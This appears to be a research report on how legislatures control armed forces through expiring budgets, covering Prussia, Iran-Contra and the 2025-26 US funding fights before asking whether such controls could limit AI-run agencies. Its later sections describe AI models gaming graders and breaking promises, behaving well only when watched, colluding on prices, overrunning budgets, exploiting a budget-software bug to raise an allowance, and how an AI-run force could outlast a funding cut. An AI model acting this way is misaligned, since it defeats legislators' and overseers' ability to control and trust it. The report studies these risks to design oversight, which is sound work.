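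Bismarck could act on this theory because the crown already had the money. Under another article of the constitution, existing taxes continued until a new law changed them. The house could refuse to approve spending, but officials could still collect taxes, and a growing economy increased what they collected. When the house rejected a loan for war with Denmark in January 1864, the government used its surpluses and reserves instead. In 1865 it raised about 13 million thalers, the Prussian currency, by giving up its rights to buy a railway.

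The government kept paying the soldiers, officials and suppliers the army needed. Soldiers swore loyalty to the king, not to the constitution. Liberal officials risked punishment if they supported the opposition, and few taxpayers were willing to stop paying taxes. The house therefore clearly had the legal power to refuse the budget, but nobody could enforce its refusal.

After Prussia defeated Austria in 1866, Bismarck asked parliament to approve the spending retrospectively. The house agreed in September by 230 votes to 75. By asking, Bismarck acknowledged that a lawful budget needed parliament's consent, but the army kept its regiments and no minister was punished. Many liberals also wanted the German unity that the enlarged army was bringing about. They might have been much less forgiving if Prussia had lost.

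In 1874 a law of the new German Empire fixed the peacetime army at 401,659 men for seven years. Parliament still voted the money annually, but it had to pay for the agreed number of soldiers, which settled much of the cost. Members of parliament served three-year terms at the time, so one vote could bind the next two parliaments. When parliament offered to fix the army's size for only three years in 1887, Bismarck called an election, won it and got another seven. The period fell to five years in 1893.

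Article 111 of Germany's present constitution deals with the gap that Bismarck exploited. It lets the government continue existing work when a budget is late, but gives it no general power to start new programmes.

### The Iran-Contra affair

A president who accepts that Congress controls public money can still try to fund a forbidden policy with money from elsewhere. In the 1980s, President Reagan's administration supported the Contras, rebels fighting the left-wing government of Nicaragua. Congress restricted this support through the Boland Amendments. The strictest, in force from October 1984, barred intelligence agencies and the Defense Department from spending their funds on the Contras' war.

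Staff of the National Security Council, which advises the president, looked for other donors. Saudi Arabia gave about $32 million, and private Americans gave smaller sums. The staff also worked with a private network that secretly sold American missiles to Iran at a profit. Congressional investigators found that the sales produced a surplus of about $16 million, of which at least $3.8 million went to the Contras.

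The cash was held in bank accounts outside the Treasury, where neither Congress nor GAO could see it. It went to foreign fighters, pilots and arms dealers, who had no reason to care whether Congress had voted the money. Congress could enforce its refusal only after the operation became public in late 1986, when Nicaraguan forces shot down a supply plane and a Lebanese magazine reported the arms sales to Iran.

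The substitute money was limited. In 1986 Congress reversed itself and voted $100 million for the Contras, about three times the Saudi contribution. The ban had reduced what officials could spend, but they had kept the rebels supplied until then. The missile sales also showed why agencies must normally deposit their receipts in the Treasury, since an agency that keeps them can use them to replace an appropriation that Congress has refused.

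Prosecutors charged 14 people and convicted 11. Appeal courts overturned two convictions, and President George H. W. Bush pardoned six of those charged, including some who had not yet stood trial. Most convictions were for lying to Congress, withholding information or related offences, because the Boland Amendments carried no criminal penalties.

Congress had been more successful in 1973, when it barred money for American combat in Indochina after 15 August. President Nixon opposed the cut-off but accepted the date because Congress had attached it to funding bills that the government needed. The bombing of Cambodia stopped on the deadline. Lawrence and colleagues also write that refusing money helped to end the Vietnam War. A few tens of millions of dollars could keep a rebel force going, but secret donations could hardly provide the fuel, bases and crews that a bombing campaign needs.

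### Armies that run businesses

An army that owns companies can have a permanent source of cash outside the budget. Estimates of this income are poor, partly because the companies publish little and partly because the estimates measure different things.

| Army | Estimate | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| China, mid-1990s | Under $1 billion to several billion dollars a year | Profits |
| Pakistan, 2007 | About $20 billion | Value of business assets |
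| Egypt, 2016 | 1.5 to 2 per cent of national output, or about $5 billion to $7 billion | Yearly output, according to the president |
| Myanmar, 1990 to 2011 | 107 billion kyat | Total dividends from one military conglomerate |

In the 1980s China's leaders held down the defence budget and encouraged military units to earn money. By the 1990s the army had about 15,000 firms, including hotels, farms, factories and trading companies. The official defence budget was around $10 billion a year, and by the higher estimates of commercial profits, the firms added a large amount to it. Local commanders held much of the cash, so even army headquarters had difficulty knowing how much there was.

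Yet in July 1998 President Jiang Zemin ordered the army to give up its businesses, and it handed over most of them. The government raised the defence budget to replace some of the lost income. Some paid services survived, such as hospitals that treated civilians, and in 2015 President Xi Jinping ordered the army to end those too. The Communist Party controlled officers' careers, so it could enforce these orders even though the army had its own income.

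The Pakistani figure comes from the military analyst Ayesha Siddiqa. Assets of $20 billion earning 5 per cent would bring in $1 billion a year, roughly a fifth of Pakistan's official defence budget at the time. Much of the income goes to foundations that provide jobs, schools and hospitals for former soldiers and their families. This money helps commanders reward loyalty but does not replace the appropriation that pays for the army's operations.

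Some outside guesses put the Egyptian army's share of the economy at 40 per cent or more. Yezid Sayigh, who has studied the army's companies in detail, considers such figures exaggerated. The official estimate may also be unreliable, because President Abdel Fattah el-Sisi, a former general, has an interest in giving a low figure. Legislatures normally decide how much money an army gets, but in 2011 Egypt's army had enough to lend the central bank $1 billion and so help finance the state. It also receives about $1.3 billion a year in American military aid, which Egypt's parliament does not appropriate.

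Amnesty International, which published the Myanmar figure in 2020, converted it to about $18 billion at the official exchange rate of about 6 kyat to the dollar. The market rate in the 2000s was often near 1,000, which would make the dividends worth only $107 million. The true total is probably higher than that, because the kyat was worth more in the early 1990s, but it is far below $18 billion. Most of the dividends went to military units, some of which were fighting in the country's internal conflicts. The army also had a second conglomerate, so these dividends were only part of its business income.

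Business income helps an army survive without a parliamentary vote, but it may not be why parliament is weak. Generals in Pakistan, Egypt and Myanmar have also ruled the country or removed elected governments, so they may own companies because they were already powerful. China's army owned thousands of firms and still obeyed the party, which also suggests that owning companies doesn't by itself give an army political power. Prussia's army had no business empire, yet it defied parliament because the king paid for it with tax revenue.

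### When the executive wants money to expire

In most of these cases, the executive wanted to spend money and the legislature refused. In a pocket rescission, the executive instead tries to avoid spending money the legislature has approved, by asking to cancel it shortly before it expires.

President Trump sent the first of his two pocket rescissions to the House of Representatives on 28 August 2025. According to GAO's *Impoundment Control Act of 1974* (2025), he asked to cancel $4.9 billion in 15 foreign aid and diplomatic accounts, all of it due to expire on 30 September. On 29 August, OMB ordered agencies to withhold the money. The Senate did not receive the request until 8 September, and the 45 days for considering it ran until 23 October, more than three weeks after the money was due to expire.

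The requested cuts included $520.5 million for international organizations and $392.5 million for international peacekeeping, but also $3,360 left in a development account from 2017. GAO asked the State Department and the US Agency for International Development whether they were withholding the money as instructed. Neither replied before GAO finished its review.

The Treasury held the cash, and officials under the president decided whether to release it. Aid organizations and international bodies were waiting for payment. They could neither collect taxes nor force an official to sign a grant, so they had to go to court. According to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a lower court ordered the administration to release the money, finding that its argument had "no support in the text" of the Impoundment Control Act.

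The administration then argued to the Supreme Court that private groups could not sue under the Act, because it left such disputes to Congress and the president. The court found this argument strong enough to let the withholding continue during the case, and also gave weight to possible harm to the president's conduct of foreign affairs. The order was not a final ruling, but it delayed the spending long enough for the money to expire.

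The Foundation for American Innovation's *Pocket Rescissions Are Not Illegal* (2025) defends the practice and describes the withholding as a temporary measure while Congress considers the request. That description fits a request made in March much better than one made in late August, when the money had only a month left before it expired.

The second pocket rescission, in September 2026, mainly affected domestic programmes, so the administration cannot rely as heavily on foreign affairs to justify it. Roll Call's *Court challenges mount over Trump's funding clawback* (2026) lists lawsuits by states including California, Michigan and Oregon, by organizations that run education grants for migrant families, and by housing groups. The housing case concerns funding for advice to people buying or renting a home or facing foreclosure. The plaintiffs' *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief*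 (2026) puts the cancellation at $56.1 million of the programme's $57.5 million, money the housing department had expected to award to about 175 organizations.

In that case, Judge Jia Cobb suspended the 30 September deadline just before the money would have lapsed. *US Judge blocks housing grant cuts while anti-DEI challenge proceeds* (Hood-Nuño, 2026) reports that Cobb had not yet decided whether to grant the groups broader relief but did not want the date to pass if they might permanently lose access to the money. The order protected only about 7 per cent of the $810 million package and did not settle the law, but it prevented the administration from winning the housing dispute through delay alone.

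Congress could also restore the money by passing a new law. In October 2026 the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities urged Congress to do this before the end of the year and to prevent further pocket rescissions. Congress would then have to approve the same funding a second time, probably over the president's objections. Expiry normally helps a legislature, which can withhold money simply by refusing a new grant, but in a pocket rescission it helps the executive, because the money lapses if Congress does nothing.

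### Paying soldiers during the 2025 funding gap

On 1 October 2025 the armed forces had no new appropriation for pay. The funding gap lasted 43 days, until 12 November, and soldiers had to keep working. They are normally paid twice a month, so the first missed payday would have been 15 October.

President Trump ordered the Pentagon to pay the troops with other available funds. For the first payday, officials drew on about $8 billion of unspent research and development money that had not yet expired. For the next, they combined money for research, procurement and military housing, including some from the reconciliation law. A private donor also gave $130 million, which attracted attention but came to only about $100 for each of the 1.3 million active-duty service members.

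The cash was again in the Treasury, but the Pentagon already had authority to commit a large amount of it for other purposes. The Pentagon had carried $382.4 billion into the fiscal year. At about $6 billion a payday, that would cover military pay for more than two and a half years if officials could ignore the purposes Congress had set. Congress had let the Pentagon carry over money so that it would have time to buy weapons, and the president drew on that money to keep paying soldiers without a new vote.

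The legal difficulty is that Congress had appropriated the research money for research, not wages. Lawrence and colleagues mention that Bobby Kogan, a budget analyst, argued that using donations for military pay also violated the two-year clause. But nobody had a strong reason to stop the payments. Soldiers wanted their wages, and members of Congress in both parties did not want to explain to them why they had not been paid. Someone who merely disapproved of the spending would also have struggled to show a court any personal injury.

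The episode shows that a funding gap puts less pressure on a president who can move money between purposes. It is weak evidence about how a president would respond if Congress deliberately refused to fund an army, because Congress was deadlocked over other matters, mainly health insurance subsidies, and had not voted to disband any troops. A president might find it harder to justify moving money after an explicit ban, like the one in 1973.

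### Homeland Security's multi-year money

The 2025 reconciliation law also gave the Department of Homeland Security a multi-year fund, mostly for immigration enforcement. The law provided nearly $320 billion for the Pentagon and homeland security together, according to another article in Just Security. Subtracting the Pentagon's $156 billion leaves about $164 billion for homeland security.

The department used part of this money during the 2025 gap to pay more than 70,000 law enforcement officers. Airport security screeners in the same department worked without pay. Both groups had lost the same annual appropriation, but only the officers could be paid with money from a law that Congress had passed months earlier.

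The difference mattered more in February 2026, when the department's annual funding lapsed again. After federal officers shot and killed two people in Minneapolis, Senate Democrats had refused to support a new appropriation without limits on immigration enforcement. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency they most wanted to restrain, could keep operating on its multi-year money. The lapse put more pressure on other parts of the department, including airport security, whose staff and passengers had little to do with the dispute.

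This weakened the opponents' bargaining position, because they were holding back money that ICE could do without for a time, while the public suffered from disruption elsewhere. The Congress elected in November 2026 faces a similar problem, because much of the multi-year money remains available until September 2029. Members who oppose the operations would need to pass a law taking the money back, which the president could veto. Under an annual appropriation, one house could have stopped new money by refusing to agree to it.

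Some legal scholars argue that ICE operates enough like an army to come under the two-year clause. Courts would probably hesitate to accept this, since ICE is a civilian law enforcement agency and the clause has never limited such agencies. Congress can act without settling the question. Just Security proposes a rule letting members object to multi-year funding for military or law enforcement personnel organized like a standing army. But the majority that wants the funding could vote to set the rule aside.

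Congress avoided another gap on 1 October 2026 by passing a temporary measure that extended funding into December, according to CBS News' *Congress passes funding bill to avoid October shutdown, pushing fight past midterms* (2026). The multi-year money remains available to Homeland Security whatever Congress does then.

### What selected cases can prove

Most of these conflicts are famous because the annual vote failed or nearly failed, so they cannot show how often it fails. An army that shrinks after a budget cut seldom causes a constitutional crisis. Commanders may also abandon plans they expect the legislature to reject, and those decisions leave almost no record. A fair estimate would need a list of every time a legislature refused military funding, including the refusals that caused no crisis.

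The cases also differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of a budget rule. Prussia already had an annual vote, so the lack of one can't explain what happened there. It also had a powerful king and a successful war. William III owed his throne to Parliament, and China's army answered to a party rather than an elected legislature.

These cases show that an annual vote is not always enough by itself to control spending. Bismarck governed without a budget for four years, and American officials supplied the Contras during a ban. But financial control over armed institutions does sometimes work. William disbanded most of his army, and the bombing of Cambodia stopped on the date Congress had set.

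An agency may have access to money that its official budget does not show. Prussia's parliament controlled spending but not tax collection. In 2025 Congress withheld the Pentagon's pay appropriation but had left it with hundreds of billions of dollars for other uses. To judge whether a refusal would work, an outsider would need to add up all the money the institution could reach, lawfully or not, and compare the total with what it must pay its people and suppliers each month.

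## AI-run agencies and militaries: would expiring budgets limit them?

The Prussian crown could ignore parliament's refusal to grant money because it could still pay its soldiers and officials. An AI-run agency, a public body in which AI systems make most spending and operating decisions, might have hardly anyone to pay. No government appears to have one yet, but armed forces already use AI for many steps in purchasing, and researchers have tested how AI systems handle money.

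### What AI already does in military purchasing

The clearest public examples are American. Konkel's *‘Digital employees’ are coming to the Defense Logistics Agency* (2026) reports that by September 2026 the Defense Logistics Agency, which buys and stores military supplies, had nearly 200 AI agents running autonomously. These programs carry out multi-step tasks without a person directing each step. In March, Bloomberg Government's *Google to Provide Pentagon With AI Agents for Unclassified Work* (2026) reported that Google was introducing agents across the Pentagon's workforce of three million, starting with routine jobs.

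An Army purchase begins with a requirements package, the documents that state what the government is buying and how the purchase complies with the law. *Army AI prototypes speed up acquisition, enable faster capability delivery* (Christ, 2026) describes a tool that can cut the time to complete one from weeks to hours, or sometimes minutes. An Army office used a prototype to award two supply contracts in fiscal 2025. Another system, Army MAX, checks a unit's request for missing documents, helps build the invitation to bid and posts it online, according to the U.S. Army's *ACC is changing how it buys AI services*.

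AI also helps to judge the bids. *Strategic IT team increasing efficiency in their requirements* (Urbaniak, 2026) describes a team at Rock Island Arsenal that had fallen behind schedule on a critical programme. The team amended a competition days before the closing date so that it could use an AI tool to evaluate the bids. "We knew little about the new system," said the team's director, who called the result a huge success.

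The same team is helping to train a system that writes requirements packages, and has tested it on a purchase of computer hardware at the end of the fiscal year. The next version is meant for 15,000 hardware requirements. Agencies already buy a lot of computer equipment in the last week of the year, and the time needed to prepare each order has helped limit how much they can buy.

These accounts come from the Army and give no prices or comparison purchases, so they show what officials are trying but not how well it works. An Army acquisition director told Christ, "We're not removing humans from the loop." But according to Federal News Network's *Industry, legal experts urge FAR Council to set standards for AI* (2026), no federal acquisition rule governed the use of AI in evaluating bids as of October. Without one, offices can largely decide how closely a person checks the AI's work.

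### Tests of AI agents that handle money

In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, an AI agent starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine for a year. It has to find suppliers, negotiate with them by email, set prices and deal with complaints. As of September 2026, the leading model was OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which finished the year with an average of $15,515. Models have improved greatly at this task. In one run of the original *Vending-Bench* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed to stock the machine, tried to close the business and then sent emergency emails about the fees it was still paying.

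The scoring rewards almost the opposite of what an expiring budget does. Only the bank balance on the last day counts, and unsold stock is worth nothing, so a good agent ends the year with plenty of cash and no stock. An agency with an expiring appropriation does best to stock up on supplies and leave no budget authority unspent. The results suggest that AI agents can plan over a year, but do not show what they would do with money they could not keep.

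AI agents also perform unevenly. *AutoVend* (2026) tests agents on a network of vending machines that share a warehouse, where each restocking visit costs money. Four of the five agents did worse than a simple rule for managing stock.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a real shop in the company's offices run by one of its Claude models. In the second phase, the AI shopkeeper had a manager, an AI "CEO" based on the same underlying model. The CEO refused more than a hundred requests to treat customers leniently, but approved about eight times as many. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent, while refunds tripled. Anthropic concluded that the CEO shared many of the shopkeeper's blind spots. Making the shopkeeper follow procedures, such as researching prices and delivery times before quoting them, helped more. The shopkeeper had no access to a payment system, so it had to check with a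 person before buying anything.

Both AIs were 2025 models, and newer ones would probably run the shop better. But two copies of a better model could still have the same weaknesses, which is a problem for any agency that uses one copy to check another.

In *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, Nabi, Alam and colleagues (2026) tested spending limits on agents by having small, freely available models repair faulty computer programs. They measured spending in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Their main test covered 136 programs, with four attempts at each under every set of conditions. Some conditions had a budget of 1,532 tokens, and others had none.

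| Conditions | Attempts that succeeded | Average tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| No budget | 73.5% | 10,088 |
| Model told of a budget that nothing enforces | 76.5% | 9,281 |
| Budget enforced, model not told | 53.5% | 630 |
| Budget enforced, model told | 57.9% | 609 |
| Budget enforced, model given an unrelated sentence instead | 60.7% | 602 |

Telling the models about a budget without enforcing it made little difference. Of the 544 attempts with an unenforced budget, 121 reached a hidden safety ceiling of 40,000 tokens, 26 times the stated budget, compared with 136 with no budget. Enforcement cut token use by 94 per cent but lowered the success rate by 20 percentage points. Once the limit was enforced, telling the models about it worked no better than adding an unrelated sentence.

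Larger models may be more attentive to a stated limit, but *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that agents often exceed hard limits and that telling them what they have spent is not enough to prevent it. In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) collected 63 real cases of agents overrunning their budgets between 2023 and 2026, but does not claim to know how common they are.

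Agents also misjudge how much they will need. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded five leading models at work on four kinds of task, including buying stock for a warehouse over 24 weeks. They replayed each record and asked the model at every step how much more it would have to spend. On every task, every model underestimated more often than it overestimated. In attempts that ended in failure, the models usually still predicted success after using 60 per cent of the budget. An official with this bias would tend to run out of money early rather than have too much left in September.

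No published test seems to have given an AI agent a budget that renews each year and lapses if unspent. Researchers could easily build one by having an agent manage a simulated office for several years, then comparing what it buys when unspent money lapses with what it buys when it can keep the money. For now, predictions about AI agents and expiring budgets have to rely on theory and on the behaviour of human agencies.

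### Models that learn to please their grader

In Niskanen's model, officials want larger budgets because their pay, reputation and power grow with the budget. An AI system has no salary, so if it sought a larger budget, the reason would be its training, its instructions or some other goal that a larger budget serves.

The closest evidence on training concerns models that learn to seek high scores from their graders. In reinforcement learning, a grader, often an automated one, scores a model's attempts at a task, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model may learn to do what its developers intended, or to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. As long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, observers can't tell from the model's behaviour which of these it has learned.

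Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate them. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of one training run, which included no safety training, and trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and company leaders who preferred honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task where they had to either keep an explicit promise or break it to finish the work.

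A late version broke the promise 87 per cent of the time when the documents said the grader rewarded finishing, and 9 per cent when they said it rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training.

The experiment did not involve budgets, so applying its findings to them is an inference. If developers rewarded a model for winning larger appropriations, it might pursue them even if its written instructions told it to request only what the agency needed. Developers could also encourage unnecessary spending by accident. The Pentagon already presents committing a high share of its funds as an achievement, and a model trained on that measure could learn to use up every appropriation whether or not the purchases were useful.

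A model that follows its grader could also learn to return money if the grader rewarded that, but the grader would have to keep its influence. Højmark and colleagues distinguish models that seek approval for its own sake from models that seek it to protect another objective, such as gaining influence later. The second kind has no reason to keep satisfying graders who can no longer affect that objective. If such a model ran an agency, it might return money every year only until the agency no longer depended on the legislature.

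### Which causes of the year-end surge would remain

An AI-run agency would not share all of a human agency's reasons for spending late in the fiscal year. The table shows whether each reason would probably apply to an AI-run agency. These answers are untested inferences.

| Cause of late or excessive spending | In an AI-run agency |
|---|---|
| Saving for emergencies | Likely to remain, because better forecasts would not remove every surprise |
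| Putting off the effort of buying | Likely to shrink, except where people must approve the purchase |
| Fear that a tender will come in too high | Likely to shrink, because there is time for a second tender |
| Late appropriations | Would remain, because the legislature causes the delay |
| Hidden reserves at each level of command | Depends on whether each part of the system has its own allowance |
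| Fear of a smaller budget next year | Would remain if the legislature treats past spending as a guide to need |
| Spending on perks | Would change form, perhaps into computing capacity the mission does not need |

An AI-run agency could also build up hidden reserves, because it would probably consist of many agents that pass work to one another rather than a single system. *Concordat* (2026) describes software in which an agent that hands over work also hands over part of its budget, so that two agents cannot spend the same allowance. If each agent kept a margin for surprises and returned it only at the end, unspent money would collect at every level, much as it does in the Navy.

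Faster purchasing could make the surge larger. In Liebman and Mahoney's model, returns to spending diminish partly because the contracting staff is fixed. Suppose AI removes some of this bottleneck, so that the value of spending in the earlier example with a budget of 100 follows a square root instead of a logarithm. The agency now spends 20 in the first half of the year if needs are low and 69.2 if they are high, instead of 33.3 and 60. When first-half needs are low, it holds back more because it can buy a great deal at once later, and second-half spending reaches 80, up from 66.7. Average second-half spending rises from 53.3 to 55.4.

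Auditors would find a year-end surge harder to criticize if AI prepared the orders. An article on DVIDS, the US military's news service, warns that rushing contracting staff leads to "increased stress, lower morale and poorer products". Researchers have looked for signs of that haste, such as competitions with one bidder and projects with low ratings. If AI prepared every order carefully, late purchases could have complete paperwork and several bidders even when the agency did not need them. GAO already gives agencies considerable discretion to decide what they need, and an AI system could write a plausible plan for almost any purchase.

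The year-end surge might also disappear without the agency spending any better. An agency that only wanted to protect next year's budget could spend all of this year's evenly across the months, and its monthly totals would look like those of an agency that spends carefully.

### Why expiry might limit an AI-run agency

Research on year-end spending deals with human officials, so the case for applying expiry to AI is also an inference. The argument starts with the treasury, which holds the cash and can refuse to pay for commitments made after the deadline, however the agency's AI was trained. Nabi and colleagues' results support having the treasury enforce the limit, since their models overran a budget they were only told about but not one that the software enforced.

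Designers of AI agents have begun to build similar controls. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes software that reserves the maximum an operation might use before it starts, then settles the actual amount afterwards. An agency similarly records an obligation and later adjusts it to match the bill. The software treats permission to act and room in the budget as separate requirements, much as an appropriation limits both purpose and amount. Adding an expiry date to such a system should not be difficult.

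Controls of this kind can have faults. An early version of the *Concordat* software let an agent increase its own allowance by transferring a negative amount to another agent. The developers fixed this in the next version. An agency's AI should therefore have no power to change the software that enforces its budget, and someone else should test that software regularly.

Another advantage of expiry is that the legislature can act without first detecting a problem, since one house can stop new money by declining to agree. Højmark and colleagues describe the difficulty of telling a trustworthy system from one that only behaves well under observation. Expiry is especially useful if legislators cannot make that distinction, because the deadline applies to both.

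Renewal also gives the legislature a regular occasion to ask questions. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) proposes measuring how much AI systems spend without supervision, as one sign of how much control people have lost. A legislature could require that figure in every budget request and refuse to renew an appropriation without it.

A model that had learned to please its graders might do very well in such reviews, because annual hearings reward agencies that appear to do good work. A year is also a long time between reviews for systems that can prepare a major purchase in an afternoon. The legislature could fund agencies one quarter at a time, but it already struggles to pass one budget a year, and more frequent votes would create more chances of a funding gap.

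Khalil and colleagues found that expiry can make motivated officials work harder, but this offers only limited support for using expiring budgets to control AI-run agencies. A legislature has the least to fear from letting an AI system keep unspent money when the system shares the legislature's goals. Expiry matters more as a control when their goals differ, and the argument about effort no longer helps in that case.

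### Hardware that outlasts the budget

An agency that expects to lose its money can buy computer chips and robots, which keep working after the money expires. Military spending on AI already goes largely on machines. According to CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Seeks $13.4 bn for AI and Autonomy FY 2026 Budget Request* (2025), $9.4 billion of the $13.4 billion request was for aerial drones and $2.4 billion was for vessels on and under the sea, together 88 per cent of the total.

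Refusing funds would reduce the capacity of such equipment only slowly. If the equipment lost 20 per cent of its value a year, as in the earlier depreciation example, and capacity fell in line with value, the agency would still have about half its capacity three years after the legislature stopped all new purchases. Soldiers would probably leave much sooner if they were not paid.

A chip loses market value when a better one appears, but it can still run the same software, so it may stay useful for longer than its price suggests. But a force that uses drones in combat loses them quickly and has to keep buying more. Refusing to fund an AI-run force would therefore limit it much faster in a long war than in peacetime or a brief seizure of power.

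Expiry could leave an AI-run force harder to control than carry-over would. A legislature can cancel unspent authority by passing a law, and in 2010 the British Treasury cancelled departments' saved entitlements with a single decision. Robots would have to be physically collected. If a deadline pushes an agency to spend its unused authority on hardware every September, the agency's reserves therefore become harder to take away. This is an inference, and it depends on how strictly other rules limit what the agency may buy.

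The deadline may also weaken before any AI-run agency exists. The Department of Defense's *Activities and Proposals in Support of Planning, Programming, Budgeting, and Execution Reform* (2025) cites the pace of technological change as a reason for more flexible budget rules. For fiscal 2027, the Pentagon also asked for $350 billion through reconciliation, outside the annual appropriations, although Breaking Defense's *With reconciliation uncertain, Pentagon eyeing plan to retool FY27 priorities with Congress* (2026) reported in September that Congress might not pass the full amount. Defense Daily's *DoD Details Massive Drone, Industrial Base Investment In FY ‘27* (2026) describes plans to raise spending on drones and the arms industry by tens of billions of dollars in the same year.

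### How long a force can run without money

Kulveit and colleagues point out that governments need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve as soldiers, which gives citizens influence even where they cannot vote. Soldiers and officials, for example, can refuse an order. States that live on oil revenue need their citizens less and tend to be less responsive to them. AI could have a similar effect on every state if it did most of the work and generated most of the tax revenue.

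*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) applies a related argument to seizures of power. Taking over a country has so far required many people's cooperation. If AI systems could replace soldiers and officials, a few leaders might no longer need that cooperation, particularly if the systems were loyal to them and not to the law. In this account the danger comes from the people who control AI, so a legislature would need to worry about an AI-run force even if its systems followed every order.

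Neither work discusses expiring appropriations, but both suggest that refusing money works partly because people stop serving when nobody pays them. A force of machines would not desert for lack of pay, so refusing money would lose that part of its effect.

A force with few people would still have bills. How long it could continue after losing its funding depends on the money it can still reach and on the payments it cannot put off:

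months of operation = money still available / monthly bills that cannot wait

Suppose four forces each have a budget of 100 a month until the legislature refuses to renew it. Each can still spend 140 in multi-year funds, and immediately stops buying new equipment.

| Type of force | Pay | Power, repairs and rented computing | New equipment | Monthly bills after refusal | Months of operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
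| Mostly soldiers | 50 | 20 | 30 | 70 | 2 |
| Machines with rented computing | 5 | 65 | 30 | 70 | 2 |
| Machines with their own computing | 5 | 30 | 65 | 35 | 4 |
| Machines with their own computing, power plants and spare parts | 5 | 5 | 90 | 10 | 14 |

The second force has replaced nearly all its soldiers but lasts no longer than the first, because it pays a computing company instead of them, and that company can cut off service when the payments stop. The last force could run for more than a year, past the next annual vote, because it owns what it needs to operate. It could have bought much of that with expiring money in earlier years.

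The numbers are invented, and real forces would not stop on the day the money ran out. American soldiers worked through the 43-day funding gap of 2025, and a supplier might extend credit to a force it thought would win. A machine force also needs people who are not on its payroll, such as workers at chip factories, repair firms and power companies. Spare money would be of little use if those people refused to deal with the force.

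How soon AI could replace those people too is uncertain. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes accounts of gradual disempowerment, including that of Kulveit and colleagues, for assuming that AI progress would continue without interruption while people lost power. According to the paper, advanced AI would also wear down the economic and political systems that society relies on, making a collapse more likely. If so, an AI-run force could have trouble getting parts and power however much money it had. That would limit the force, but only through a breakdown that also harmed everyone else.

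### When the agency writes its own evidence

A yearly vote does little to limit an agency's budget if legislators rely on the agency to tell them what it needs. In Niskanen's model, the agency can obtain an oversized budget because it alone knows its costs. An AI-run agency could have a similar advantage if it produced both its budget request and the analysis that others used to judge the request.

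A small version of this arrangement already exists. At Fort Hood in Texas, Army AI agents draft descriptions of the work a contractor must do, and another agent reviews such descriptions. Both the units that want the work and the contracting staff who are supposed to check their requests can use all these agents, according to DVIDS's *418th Contracting Support Brigade using AI streamline contract support* (2026). The agents may well improve the documents, but if the same kind of model writes and reviews them, the reviewer may miss the writer's mistakes, as the AI manager did in Anthropic's shop.

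The Pentagon also writes the books that justify its budget to Congress. Its *DOD PPBE Reform Implementation Plan* includes better justification books, new analysis tools and more standardized data for Congress by 2028. Better data should help legislators, as long as someone outside the Pentagon can check how it was compiled.

Independent cost estimates are the natural remedy. The estimators would need their own access to prices, delivery records and the equipment, because even a careful analyst will reach the agency's conclusions if the agency selects all the data. Congress could also ask how much work the agency would do at several prices, as Miller and Moe suggest. That weakens the agency's control over its cost information but does not reveal waste, since an agency that wants slack will still overstate its costs.

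Estimators might use an AI model from a different company to avoid shared blind spots, but this helps only if the two models do not cooperate. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a test in which models from three developers ran competing machines and could email one another under pseudonyms. They began to coordinate prices, although the model that had suggested a minimum price soon undercut it. Those models could all gain from higher prices, while an estimating model would have no such incentive unless its operators gave it one. Even so, an agency's AI should not be able to communicate privately with the AI that checks its budget.

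### Limits on hardware, payments and power

Hardware keeps working after the funds that paid for it expire, so a legislature could limit the hardware directly. Germany's army law of 1874 set the number of soldiers directly. A modern equivalent could cap the number of armed drones or the computing capacity an agency may own, and require a new vote every year to keep operating them. The agency would then gain nothing by buying more than the cap allowed at the end of the fiscal year.

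Inspectors can count aircraft more easily than they can measure computing capacity. A cap on the number of chips would also loosen as chips improved. If new chips did twice as much work every two years, an agency that replaced all its chips that often would have four times the capacity after four years without exceeding the cap. The legislature would need to base the limit on what the hardware can do, revise it often, and include hardware that the agency rents or borrows from contractors.

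The agency should not control its own payments either. In Anthropic's shop, the AI could reach the money only through a person. A treasury could do the same on a larger scale by paying suppliers itself and checking each payment against an appropriation still in force. But the treasury would not be independent of the agency if it used an AI system that took instructions from the agency or the official who ran it.

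Electricity is a second point of control, because chips stop immediately without it and robots have to recharge. An outside utility can refuse to supply a force that depends on it, so a legislature might forbid an AI-run agency to own power plants or large stores of fuel. But armed forces have good military reasons to want both. An enemy could attack the power lines, and backup generators keep a base running when the grid fails. A rule strict enough to keep the force dependent on the utility could therefore make it unreliable in war.

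Whoever controls payments and the power supply can also defy the legislature. The pocket rescissions of 2025 and 2026 showed that officials who release money can withhold it from programmes that Congress wants. A treasury that could switch off an AI-run army could disable one that the legislature had lawfully funded, perhaps during a political dispute. One answer is to let the treasury stop payments only when an appropriation has ended, and to let a court order the release of money that is still available. The court would have to act within days, since a slow ruling could again come after the money had expired.

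Separate control would also require people willing to use it. Cutting off an army's funding during a foreign crisis could leave the country undefended. Kulveit and colleagues also expect competition between states to create strong pressure to hand military functions to AI. A legislature could more easily refuse to fund one class of weapons, or one year's growth in computing capacity, while it still had human forces to rely on. Once it had disbanded them, it would have to either fund the AI-run force or have no army.
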